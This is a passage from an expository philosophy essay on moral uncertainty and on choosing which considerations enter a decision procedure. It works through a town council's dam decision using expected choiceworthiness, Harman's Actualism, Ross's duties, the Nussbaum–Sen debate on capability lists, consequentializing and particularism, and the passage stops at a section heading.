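# Moral uncertainty and the choice of which ethical considerations to include in a decision procedure

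## What the agent must decide, and what can be missing from its list

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles or values rather than facts. A diner may know how a farmer raised and slaughtered an animal and still not know whether animals have the kind of moral standing that would make it wrong to eat one. Seventeenth-century theologians argued at length over what a person in that position should do. Jansenists held that one ought to avoid an act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits would allow an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The problem resurfaced towards the end of the twentieth century, often in writing on abortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* dates sustained attention to it from the publication of Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty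 and Its Consequences* in 2000.

Much of that literature begins with an agent who already has the rival moral views and only has to weigh them. An actual decision-maker must first list the considerations it will weigh. A consideration is anything that counts morally for or against an option, such as a harm, a right or a promise. No one can list everything that matters, so the agent chooses, often without noticing, what its reasoning will cover, and weighing the listed considerations carefully does not correct for the ones left out.

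### The ledger and the standard behind it

The list can be written as a table, called the ledger, with a column for each option and a row for each consideration. Each cell holds a score for how strongly that consideration counts for or against that option. The agent combines the scores in each column and picks the option that comes out best. Drawing up the ledger and choosing in this way is one decision procedure, meaning a set of steps an agent follows to reach a choice. A criterion of rightness, by contrast, is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can calculate it.

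Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, drew this distinction to defend the view that the right act is the one that does the most for overall welfare. Critics had complained that applying the view to concrete situations led to practical difficulties or paradoxes. Bales answered that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A utilitarian can admit that nobody could trace all the effects of building a bridge and still hold that those effects determine whether building it was right.

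A complete criterion can therefore coexist with an incomplete procedure, and gaps in an agent's list of considerations are not evidence of gaps in morality. But the criterion doesn't help the agent fill those gaps. A town council that resolves to do whatever is best, all things considered, has stated a standard without listing anything to consider. The longest list is not necessarily the best one, either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even if maximising expected value is what makes an act right, calculating expected value may be a poor or impossible way to find that act. Experience can show which shortcuts work well for familiar, short-run effects. It is much less clear how anyone would learn which ones work well for effects a century away.

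A decision procedure must also rely on what the agent knows, as the philosopher Frank Jackson showed with the case of a doctor, Jill. Her patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, and that B and C are equally likely to be the cure. B and C then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has a value of 90. In the objective sense of "ought", which depends on how the world really is, Jill ought to prescribe the drug that cures, but she doesn't know which one that is. In the subjective sense, which depends on what she knows, she ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three. Whether moral doubt should affect choice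 is a question about this subjective "ought".

### Four gaps

Suppose a council must decide whether to dam a river, build a smaller weir, or wait a year. The dam would force many families out of the valley, and the weir only a few. The council's understanding of this choice can fall short in four ways, and fixing one often does nothing to fix another.

The council may not know the facts, such as how often the river will flood or what the harvest will be with irrigation. In that case, it can assign probabilities and commission a survey.

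It may know the facts and still be unsure which moral theory is correct, a question that a survey of the valley can't settle. Its members may all agree on how many families would have to go and how much poorer they would be, but still be unsure whether forcing people out of their homes is wrong in itself or bad only to the extent that it leaves them worse off.

An agent who is unaware of a possibility or a consideration does not have it in mind at all, and so assigns it no probability, not even a low one. The agent may lack the necessary concept, may never have had the thought, or may have thought hard about the matter years ago and fail to recall it now. Robert Nozick's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows, is of Neolithic people trying to anticipate their effects on the twenty-first century, who could not even have framed the key questions. In the council's case,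 suppose that its predecessors once promised the valley's families that they could stay, and that nobody now in office remembers. The promise would then have no row in the council's ledger.

Lastly, the council may have an incomplete ranking. It lists the farmers' livelihoods and the beauty of the wild river, understands both, and cannot say that either outweighs the other or that they are exactly equal. More facts or a longer list may not resolve the difficulty. An incomplete ranking also violates a rule in the usual theory of rational choice, which holds that if two options are both permissible, adding a third leaves them either both permissible or both impermissible. If a dam and an untouched river are incomparable, the council may choose either. But if the council then considers a second dam design, identical but slightly cheaper, the original design is no longer permissible because the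 cheaper one is better. Leaving the river alone is still permissible because neither dam is better than that.

What follows is mainly about unawareness, which is close to ignorance of fact. The hard part is thinking to ask whether anyone ever promised the families anything. Once a clerk asks, the council is no longer unaware of the promise and can look it up in the archive. Even if nobody asks, the council can suspect that its table is incomplete and keep an entry for "something not on this list", giving it some probability without describing what it covers.

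### Credence, choiceworthiness and the council's numbers

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are, according to a given moral theory. It is deliberately broader than "goodness". If, according to a theory, the council does wrong by evicting people, and not merely by letting them become poorer, that wrong can count in an option's choiceworthiness.

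With these two quantities the council can compute expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum, over theories, of its credence in the theory times the option's choiceworthiness on that theory. For an option A and theories T₁ to Tₙ:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. When the facts are uncertain too, each CW is already an average over the possible outcomes, so the dam's score allows for the chance of dry years. Many philosophers who take moral uncertainty seriously, including MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend some version of the rule that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

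The council is considering two moral theories. According to the welfare theory, all that matters is how well people's lives go. According to the eviction theory, welfare matters, but forcing people from their homes is an additional wrong. The council has assigned the following numbers to them.

| | Credence | Dam | Weir | Year's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare theory | 0.6 | 100 | 80 | 60 |
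| Eviction theory | 0.3 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| Something else | 0.1 | no score | no score | no score |

We can read the ledger from the table. Its first row is welfare, with scores of 100 for the dam, 80 for the weir and 60 for waiting. Its second row is the wrong of eviction, with scores of −60, −10 and 0 for the same options. The welfare theory counts only the first row, while the eviction theory counts both.

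That reading assumes that a point means the same on both theories, which the council may accept for now. On the two named theories alone, the dam scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 72, the weir 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 69, and waiting a year 0.6 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 = 54. The dam leads the weir by 3 points, but a tenth of the council's credence is still uncounted.

### Whether moral doubt should affect the choice at all

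Under this method, a small shift in credence can change the decision. If the council moved 0.06 of its credence from the welfare theory to the eviction theory, the dam and the weir would tie at 68.4, and any larger shift would favour the weir. Some philosophers think such shifts should make no difference, because the council ought to act on the true moral theory, whatever its members believe about morality.

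*The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) starts with an agent who is 90 per cent sure that an act is a minor moral duty and 10 per cent sure that it is deeply wrong. Harman appeals to blame to argue against Uncertaintists, her name for people who reason that this agent should hold back. Their advice seems natural, much like buying home insurance against a fire that probably will not happen.

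Harman begins with Anne, who gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure but is in fact poison. Anne is blameless because she did what she subjectively ought to have done, and Harman generalises that a person is to blame for an act only if she subjectively ought not to have done it. If moral beliefs help to determine what a person subjectively ought to do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view and acts on it does as she subjectively ought, and is blameless too. But Max, who works for a Mafia family, is sincerely convinced that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are in danger. Harman thinks Max is clearly blameworthy, because he knows that he is killing innocent people and knowing this is enough to make him so. She concludes that moral beliefs do not help to determine what a person subjectively ought to do, and that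 Uncertaintism is therefore false.

A defender of the excuse might say that Max is to blame only for forming his beliefs carelessly. Harman replies that this makes Max's guilt far too small, since it blames him for acquiring an opinion and not for the killings. Harman also argues that Max need not have been careless, because ethics is hard, and people who think about it a normal amount and take other people's arguments seriously still end up with terrible views.

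Harman defends Actualism, the view that what people subjectively ought to do usually depends on their non-moral beliefs and the moral theory that is actually true. Moral beliefs matter only when they are evidence about non-moral facts, as when an adviser who shares the agent's values warns that pressing an unmarked button might be gravely wrong, and the agent infers that the button might kill someone. Actualism has the same implications as Uncertaintism in many cases that seem to support Uncertaintism. A slaveholder with a 10 per cent credence in abolitionism should stop beating the people he has enslaved, but his reason is that he knows he is beating captives. The two views disagree about Bob, who promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother, but now has a 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough,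 the Uncertaintist must advise Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that she could fairly resent him if he refused.

Brian Weatherson reaches a similar conclusion from the psychology of good people. They care about their friends, about suffering and about keeping their word. Someone who acts according to how likely an act is to be wrong cares instead about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and Weatherson regards that as a kind of fetish. The stock example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but doesn't because he feels compassion for him. Most readers admire Huck for this. Brian Hedden argues for the same conclusion on the more technical ground that no one can compare how much is at stake on different moral theories.

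Actualism directs the council to the weir if eviction is a serious enough wrong and to the dam if only welfare counts, but the council does not know which is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point and adds that people who do what they believe is right seem to deserve some credit over people who do what they believe is wrong, even when their beliefs are mistaken. Such people are at least conscientious. This answers Harman only partly, since Max is conscientious too. But a person can be both conscientious and guilty, and the council is asking how to decide, not how it will be judged later.

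Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, also disputes the charge of fetishism. He identifies as crucial to the argument the premise that acting on one's moral uncertainty necessarily involves the suspect kind of motive. That premise seems too strong, since a councillor who switches to the weir because she thinks the families may have a claim to stay is thinking about the families. In his reply to Harman, *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli uses epistemic probabilities instead of subjective ones, so that what matters is the agent's evidence and not how sure the agent feels. Max's certainty then doesn't help him unless his evidence supported it. Harman could still ask about a case in which Max's evidence did support it, though it is hard to say what such evidence would be.

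Podgorski gives a more surprising argument in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*. An honest angel who knows exactly what is good and bad leaves Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She shakes it and hears a squeal that only two creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. Heloise divides her credence evenly between two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, these values are swapped. She should obviously open the box, because whichever theory is true, the angel will have packed the creature that is good to release.

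Someone who ignores moral uncertainty cannot reach that answer. Heloise gives a probability of 0.5 to each creature, so if Theory A is true, the expected value of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, against 0 for leaving it shut. She therefore leaves it shut, although she knows that opening it would be better. Changing the numbers or the attitude to risk will not help. In a companion case, a truthful devil leaves a box and promises that it contains something very bad. Heloise's beliefs about which creature is inside are the same in both cases, so any rule based only on her factual beliefs must give the same advice about both boxes and will be wrong about one of them.

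Podgorski acknowledges that the standard formula for expected choiceworthiness also fails here. Each theory yields −0.5 for opening the angel's box, and so does their average. But the formula is easy to repair. When Heloise scores an option on a theory, she should use the factual probabilities she would have if that theory were true. On Theory A the angel's box certainly holds an azzip, and on Theory B a buzzip, so opening it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Opening the devil's box scores −2. A view that gives moral credences no role cannot be repaired this way.

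Podgorski also imagines a case without angels. His friend Ulrikke is wiser than he is and spends her Saturdays on whatever cause is worthiest, so his guess about where to find her depends on which moral theory he takes to be true. The council would be in a similar position if it relied on a surveyor who picked sites by her own excellent moral judgement and did not explain her choices. If the council's estimates of floods and harvests would be the same whichever theory were true, the repair leaves the figures in the table unchanged.

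Defenders of Actualism can reply that Heloise, like Huck, should respond to the suffering she might cause and not to her belief that opening the box would be good. Podgorski thinks this is probably their best reply, but it has a serious drawback. Huck's case suggests only that a decent person need not be moved solely by beliefs about rightness, while the reply needs the much stronger claim that those beliefs are irrelevant. If they were, it would be a mystery why anyone bothers to think about ethics before acting. Pamela Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2021), disagrees about how serious the problem is. She finds the existing versions of the argument indecisive, constructs stronger ones, and concludes that those who exclude moral uncertainty can escape even these. So Podgorski's cases make Actualism harder to accept but don't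 refute it.

The case for letting moral doubt count seems better for an agent in the council's position, mainly because the alternative gives it no guidance. But much of the problem of the missing row would remain even if Harman were right. She holds that people are to blame when they fail to care adequately about what in fact matters morally. A council that drew up its ledger without ever thinking of the families in the valley might have failed in this way.

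### Whether people treat moral ignorance as an excuse

Harman relies heavily on the judgement that Max is plainly to blame, and psychologists can test whether other people share such judgements. In *Uncertain facts or uncertain values?*, Theisen and Germar (2024) took the necessary first step of testing whether people distinguish doubt about facts from doubt about values. Theisen's doctoral thesis, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty* (2024), reports that they found two psychological dimensions that closely track the philosophers' distinction. It also reports that lay people did not see moral ignorance as an excuse, which Theisen took to cast doubt on whether they think moral uncertainty should enter into moral decisions at all.

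The published version of the work on excuses, Theisen and Andow's *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance* (2026), makes more cautious claims. It reports two preregistered experiments with 500 participants in total. Participants judged people who had committed everyday moral transgressions without knowing that their acts were wrong, and assigned blame separately for the act and for the ignorance behind it. Theisen and Andow tested three possible influences on blame: whether the wrongdoer had met the ordinary obligations of moral inquiry, whether the moral evidence available to them was biased, and how difficult the moral question was.

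Ignorance that came from biased evidence reduced blame for both the act and the belief, but only slightly. Whether the wrongdoer had inquired properly made no consistent difference. Harder moral questions went with less blame, independently of any excuse that ignorance supplied. Blame for the act and blame for the belief were strongly correlated. One would expect this if Harman is right that the act and the belief come from the same failure to care, but also if people blame the act because they blame the belief, so the correlation does not decide between her and her opponents.

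In a further analysis, however, ignorance had a moderate to large excusing effect among participants who accepted both that the wrongdoer had inquired properly and that the evidence was biased. Theisen and Andow present this result as exploratory. Only a third of the participants concerned accepted both claims, and they may well have been more lenient to begin with. Theisen and Andow conclude that ignorance can excuse in principle, but that many people are reluctant to believe that a conscientious person could be cut off from the moral truth. Harman, by contrast, thinks that conscientious people often go wrong and are still guilty when they do.

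These experiments have limited bearing on the council in any case. The people in them did not know that what they were doing was wrong, whereas the council already gives a credence of 0.3 to the theory on which eviction is wrong in itself. Harman and the Uncertaintists agree that "I didn't know it was wrong" is a poor defence for someone who thought it might well be.

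## Drawing up the list of considerations

The council's ledger has two rows, welfare and the wrong of eviction, because its members happened to have two moral theories in mind. An agent that wants a better list can start from a theory of value, someone else's list of duties, the people the decision will affect, or an attempt to imagine how the decision will look afterwards. None of these methods produces a complete list, but they tend to leave out different considerations, so it helps to use more than one.

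### Where a list can come from

Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism ranks outcomes only by the pleasures and pains they contain. A council that accepted it would need only one row in its ledger and, unlike with the other methods, would know that its list was complete. But if the theory is wrong about what matters, every ledger based on it will have the same gap. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, made this objection to G. E. Moore's broader view that right acts are those that produce the most good of any kind. On Moore's view, a woman's neighbours matter only as possible beneficiaries of her actions. But they may also be her creditors, her friends or people she has made a promise to, and Ross held that each of these relations is the basis of a duty.

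Ross listed prima facie duties to keep promises, make up for one's past wrongs, repay services, prevent distributions of happiness that don't match people's merits, benefit others, improve oneself and not injure anyone. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if nothing else of moral significance were at stake. Ross offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality". To the objection that it was unsystematic, he replied that his rivals drew up their lists of goods by the same method, reflecting on what people really think, and that being faithful to those convictions mattered more than having a tidy scheme.

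The council can use Ross's headings as prompts. It can ask whether the town ever promised the valley's families anything (the duty to keep promises), which nobody in office had considered, and whether an earlier council wronged them (the duty of reparation). The wild river's beauty, however, has no heading of its own. Ross thought the main things good in themselves were virtue, knowledge and, within limits, pleasure, so his list covers the river's beauty only through its benefits to people.

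The families may well remember the promise even if no councillor does. Sabina Alkire's participatory approach, one of the methods named in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, takes its list from the people affected. But people who have lived with second-class status often adjust their wants to it and may not mention what they have learned to do without. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003) credits the economist Amartya Sen with showing how seriously this distorts surveys of what women want. The council also cannot consult people who have not yet been born.

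Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection uses something like regret to assess decisions. The agent imagines each major course that events could foreseeably take, looks back on the decision from points along the way as well as from the end, and judges it by what the agent knew when making it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If the company makes the beauty product, its managers can later reproach themselves for passing up the chance to save lives, but if it chooses the research and the research fails, they have nothing to reproach themselves for because they knowingly accepted that risk.

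Kolker and colleagues use retrospection to choose between options after settling which considerations count, but retrospection can also reveal missing considerations. The council might picture a public meeting ten years after building the dam, with harvests as good as predicted and the former residents still angry. If its two rows don't account for that anger, the council probably needs to add a third row.

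### Nussbaum, Sen and the fixed list

A capability is something a person is actually able to do or be. Nussbaum and Sen both prefer capabilities to income as a measure of how well off people are, partly because a disabled person may be able to do far less than someone else with the same income. They disagree about whether a theorist should say which capabilities count.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She justifies them as requirements of a life worthy of human dignity. She argues that a society that leaves any citizen below a threshold level of any of them is not fully just, however rich it is, and that it cannot make up for neglecting one by promoting the others.

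Nussbaum argues that Sen's appeal to freedom in general is too vague to guide anyone. Landowners' freedom to keep their land obstructs land reform, and industry's freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Some freedoms are inherently unjust, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself but can be badly used, as male strength can. Nussbaum finds this absurd for inherently unjust freedoms. How strongly people want a freedom doesn't determine whether it is a basic entitlement either. Motorcyclists might pay a great deal to ride without helmets, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but only the right to vote is a basic entitlement. She also thinks it is dangerous to let each society choose its own list, because so many traditional ideas of justice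 have treated women as second-class citizens.

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) objects to a single list of capabilities that theorists settle in advance for every purpose, though he accepts lists in general and has drawn up several. Leaving a capability off such a list gives it zero weight, whatever the exercise is for and whatever the social conditions. When he helped Mahbub ul Haq design the Human Development Index, they used a very short list based on available statistics, because they wanted a rough measure of basic quality of life that would capture what national income missed. Other purposes need other lists, and so do other social conditions. In India in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country, but the internet has since made that capability important.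 Public argument can also reveal capabilities that people had hardly noticed, as when feminist economists drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles.

The same reasoning applies to weights. *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen 2004) leaves both the selection of capabilities and their weights to public discussion in each context. During a famine, being well fed may deserve priority over being well sheltered, while shelter may deserve priority where people have enough to eat but nowhere to live.

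Nussbaum describes her list as open-ended, has already revised it, and wants each nation to work out the details for itself. Sen expects some basic capabilities to appear on every society's list and calls hers extremely useful for defining minimal rights. They still disagree about whether an entitlement can be justified before the public has accepted it. Nussbaum says it can, and cites the demands of Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Sen thinks such claims stand only if they would survive open and informed discussion that includes people outside the society in question. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, objects that Sen treats deliberation itself as valuable without having reached that judgement through deliberation, which would mean that his procedure starts with one item already on its list.

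For the council, a standing list is most useful before the public hearing. Nussbaum's heading on other species would put the river's wildlife on the agenda even if no one at the hearing mentioned it. But Sen has the better case about the final list of considerations, because the council's old promise is not a capability, and councillors who treated Nussbaum's ten headings as exhaustive would have no reason to look for it.

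### Finding gaps by comparing cases

Sen also offers a test for any list of considerations. Every principle of choice uses some kinds of information and excludes others, and Sen (2011), in *Information and invariance in normative choice*, proposes judging a principle by what it "rules out". Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes this exclusion as a kind of invariance, since the judgement must stay the same when only the excluded information changes. Let I(x) be all the information about a situation x that a principle uses. If I(x) = I(y), the principle must rank x and y equally, however much they differ in other ways. Anyone who thinks one of them is morally worse must therefore allow more information or give up the principle.

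When Gandhi fasted in protest against British rule, he was as badly nourished as a famine victim. A decision procedure that counted only nourishment would give the two the same score, although Gandhi could have eaten and the famine victim could not. Counting what people are able to do, as well as what they actually do, distinguishes the two cases.

Sen tests his own approach in the same way. He imagines Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities then order her to go out, she still spends the evening as she wanted, but they have violated her freedom by forcing her. Sen concludes that capabilities can't adequately represent the fairness of a process. He also notes that women tend to live longer than men who receive the same care. Someone who cared only about equal capability to live long could therefore argue for giving women less medical attention than men with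 the same illness, which would be unfair in a way that capabilities don't capture.

The council can test its ledger by imagining two valleys with the same farms, floods and number of families, except that in one of them an earlier council promised the families that they could stay. The dam scores 72 in both. If the councillors think it would be harder to justify in the valley with the promise, they need a row for promises. They can see this before they know which valley is theirs, and it gives the clerk a reason to search the archive for such a promise.

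The councillors can draw further pairs from Ross's list. They can change one feature at a time, supposing that the valley's people once sheltered the town during a flood, or that an earlier council cheated them over water rights, and ask whether the dam's score should change. They will not always agree. A councillor who accepts the welfare theory will say that a promise makes no difference if everyone's life goes equally well in both valleys. The test can't settle that dispute, but it shows the council which theories need a row for promises. The test also depends on someone thinking of the right pair.

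### What makes a good set of rows

Once the council has a longer list, it has to turn that list into rows it can score. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) lists five requirements for a set of attributes, the measures a decision-maker uses to compare options.

| Requirement | Meaning | How the dam ledger could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The rows cover every important aspect of the decision | It has no row for the promise |
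| Operational | The people deciding can understand each row and score it | No two councillors agree on what "the spirit of the valley" means |
| Decomposable | The people deciding can judge one part of the problem at a time | Irrigation is worth little if the farmers who would use it have left |
| Non-redundant | No effect counts twice | Lost farm income appears under welfare and again in its own row |
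| Minimal | The list is as short as the problem allows | Wheat, barley and oats have separate rows |

Double counting can easily change the council's decision. Suppose a councillor adds a row for the income that displaced farmers will lose, with scores of −20 for the dam, −5 for the weir and 0 for waiting. The welfare scores of 100 for the dam and 80 for the weir already include this loss. Both named theories count welfare, so the new row enters both, with a combined credence of 0.9. The dam loses 0.9 × 20 = 18 points and falls from 72 to 54. The weir loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points and falls from 69 to 64.5. The dam's 3-point lead becomes a 10.5-point lead for the weir, though nobody has learned anything new about the valley. Any duplicate row would reverse the result if it scored the dam more than 3⅓ points below the weir.

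Two rows can refer to the same event without double counting, as long as they don't count the same reason twice. Forcing a family out may both make them poorer and break a promise to them, and Ross saw no reason why a situation should not have several features that each matter morally. To score the wrong of eviction, the councillors can imagine compensating the families fully enough to leave them no worse off, and ask how strong an objection would remain. Only that remaining objection belongs in the eviction row, because the welfare row covers the rest.

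Completeness conflicts with minimality. If the council splits welfare into harvests, flood safety, health, schooling, fishing and the grief of leaving home, it is less likely to forget the grief. But it must then give each option six welfare scores instead of one and decide how much each row counts. Overlaps also become harder to spot, because the ledger, including the eviction row, grows from two rows to seven, and the number of pairs to check for double counting grows from 1 to 21.

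How long the list should be depends partly on its purpose. Sen and Haq could accept a very short list because their index was meant only as a rough measure. The council will use its list to decide whether families lose their homes. In experiments, people omit many objectives that they later recognise as important, so the council should probably begin with too many rows. It should also watch for items that get dropped merely because they are hard to measure, such as the loss of a community, which is much harder to score than the loss of a harvest.

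### What a ledger of consequences can hold

If the ledger is supposed to list consequences, it's unclear how it can have a row for the promise, because the council made the promise years ago and so it can't be a consequence of building the dam now. The usual solution is to consequentialize the duty, which means representing it as a feature of the outcomes that the agent is choosing between. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, philosophers now standardly take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent performed it. The outcome of building the dam therefore includes the council's having broken its promise, and the council can count that against the dam in the ledger even if nobody's life goes worse as a result.

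Treating an act as bad is not enough to represent a constraint, which is a rule against doing something even when doing it would prevent more of the same. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If broken promises are just bad, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his. Most people think he should not. Those who want to accommodate this view make the ranking of outcomes depend on who is choosing. They say Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl keep theirs.

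The council can do something similar by rewording a row. Suppose the neighbouring towns will clear two valleys just like this one unless the council builds its dam. If the row counts evictions by anyone, building gets −60 and refusing gets −120, so the row favours evicting the families. If it counts only evictions by this council, building still gets −60 but refusing gets 0, so it favours refusing.

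Moral permissions need a different device, because a procedure that always selects the act with the highest total can't allow an act that is permissible but not best. For example, a man with a severe headache might give his last aspirin to a stranger with a mild headache. This results in more pain overall, but it seems permissible. Self/other utilitarianism allows it by ranking outcomes twice, once by how good they are for everyone and once by how good they are for everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both.

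Another mechanical recipe, the Footian Procedure, is named after Philippa Foot. For any moral theory, it ranks the outcome of each act the theory permits above the outcome of each available act it forbids. The procedure fails if the theory judges A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, since an ordinary ranking can't go in a circle. Campbell Brown argues that it also fails where every available act is wrong. If a theory held that damming the river, building the weir and waiting would each wrong somebody, the council's ledger would still rank one of them first.

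Some critics think consequentializing is a gimmick that relabels wrong acts as bad outcomes. Others object that it gets the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and Ross both argued that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking it was wrong. Christopher Howard makes a related objection using a case in which gangsters will kill five people unless the agent kills a sixth. He says consequentializers must explain why killing the sixth is wrong by appealing to the agent's self-indulgent preference for clean hands, when the natural explanation is the value of the sixth person. Defenders answer that this person's value can explain why the agent ought to prefer not to kill, and that this preference explains why killing is wrong.

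Some people who consequentialize don't need to win that argument. Seth Lazar says his interest is purely instrumental, because putting duties in this form lets him use decision theory when information is imperfect. The council's position is much the same, and the charge of gimmickry does it little harm, but losing the explanation of why eviction is wrong could do more. A score of −60 doesn't show whether the wrong would shrink if the families agreed to go, or if the town rebuilt their village on higher ground. The councillors can work that out only if they know the reason eviction is wrong, so they should write it next to the row.

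### A consideration written for a machine

Councillors can settle such doubts as they come up, but a computer program needs the answers in advance. Kolker and colleagues formally define a moral consideration as a set of five parts, ⟨W, J, Q, ⪯, ≈⟩. Two of their examples show what each part does.

| Part | What it specifies | Utility | Breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | The kind of value that the consideration uses | Any real number | Yes or no |
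| J | The value of each step from one state to the next | −10 for each death | Yes if the step breaks the law |
| Q | How to combine values with their probabilities | Probability-weighted sum | Yes if any possible outcome has a yes |
| ⪯ | Which values are better | Higher numbers | No is better than yes |
| ≈ | When two values count as the same | They differ by less than a small amount | They are identical |

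The program needs the last part to tell when its estimates have stopped changing.

In the running example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he steals it, the probabilities are 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die. Each death counts as −10, so the utility of stealing is 0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. If he waits the two hours until his next delivery, he has a 0.16 chance of surviving, which gives a utility of 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4, so utility favours stealing. The second consideration favours waiting, because stealing scores a yes and waiting a no, and the definition doesn't put the two considerations on a common scale.

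By this standard the council's eviction row is unfinished, because it has a score for families who will certainly have to leave but no rule for combining scores with probabilities. If the reservoir had an even chance of flooding another hamlet, a probability-weighted sum would count half the harm of clearing it, while a yes-or-no rule would treat the risk as a certainty. The right rule depends on whether the row represents a harm to be weighed against other considerations or a constraint, and constraints are hard to apply under risk.

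The definition specifies what a program needs for each consideration, but not which considerations to include. Kolker and colleagues assume a finite set of them and leave the choice of moral theories to the people who must approve the system, such as its owners, regulators and those it affects.

### Whether any list can work

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that any finite list could be adequate. Ross thought that having made a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it. Dancy denies that moral features always count in the same direction. In an example from *Moral Reasons* (1993), he borrows a book from a friend and then discovers that the friend stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to that person, but Dancy says that in this case it is no reason at all,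 not even one outweighed by the library's claim.

If Dancy is right, a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. Moving families out of the valley normally counts against a scheme, but it would count in favour if the soil were poisoned and the families had been begging the town to rehouse them. The council could add "unless they want to leave" to the eviction row, but that exception might need one of its own, for families who want to leave only because the town has let their road collapse. Dancy doubts that adding exceptions ever produces a rule that holds in every case.

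Defenders of principles reply that a feature's force can vary with its context without varying randomly. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), propose default principles. On such a principle, the council's promise to do something is a reason to do it unless another feature of the situation explains why it isn't. This is compatible with the stolen book, but it gives little help to someone who doesn't already know what would cancel the reason. Pekka Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009) ties the exceptions to whatever makes the feature matter. If eviction is wrong because it overrides people's control over their own homes, then that reason doesn't apply to rehousing families at their own request, and the council doesn't have to foresee this case as an exception. The families with the ruined road are different, because the town has already taken away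 much of that control.

Even Dancy accepts that some considerations are reasons by default, unless something in the situation switches them off. This concession is enough to justify putting them on the list. The council is deciding about one valley, so it needs to remember to ask about eviction and judge how much it matters there, but eviction doesn't have to count for −60 everywhere. Particularism is a stronger objection to copying scores from one ledger into the next than to listing considerations.

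Some particularists would go further and do without the list, relying on trained judgment to see what matters in each case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) argues that this works poorly in novel situations, such as deciding whether courts should enforce surrogacy contracts, because people's moral perceptions are unreliable there. A council considering its first dam is in a similar position.

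A program has less room to adjust than a council, which can recognise an exception when a family raises it at the hearing. Kolker and colleagues tested both an absolute ban on stealing and a version that permits Hal to steal if he compensates Carla, but they had to write that exception in before the program ran.

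## Deciding which considerations to set aside

Leaving a consideration out of the ledger has the same effect on the result as scoring every option equally on it. So once the council has thought of a consideration, it needs a reason to leave it out. It must have reason to believe either that equal scores would be about right, or that it should decide without the consideration even though they would not be. To justify an omission, people usually say that the effects cancel out, that nobody can estimate them, or that they are too unlikely to matter.

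### Effects that cancel out

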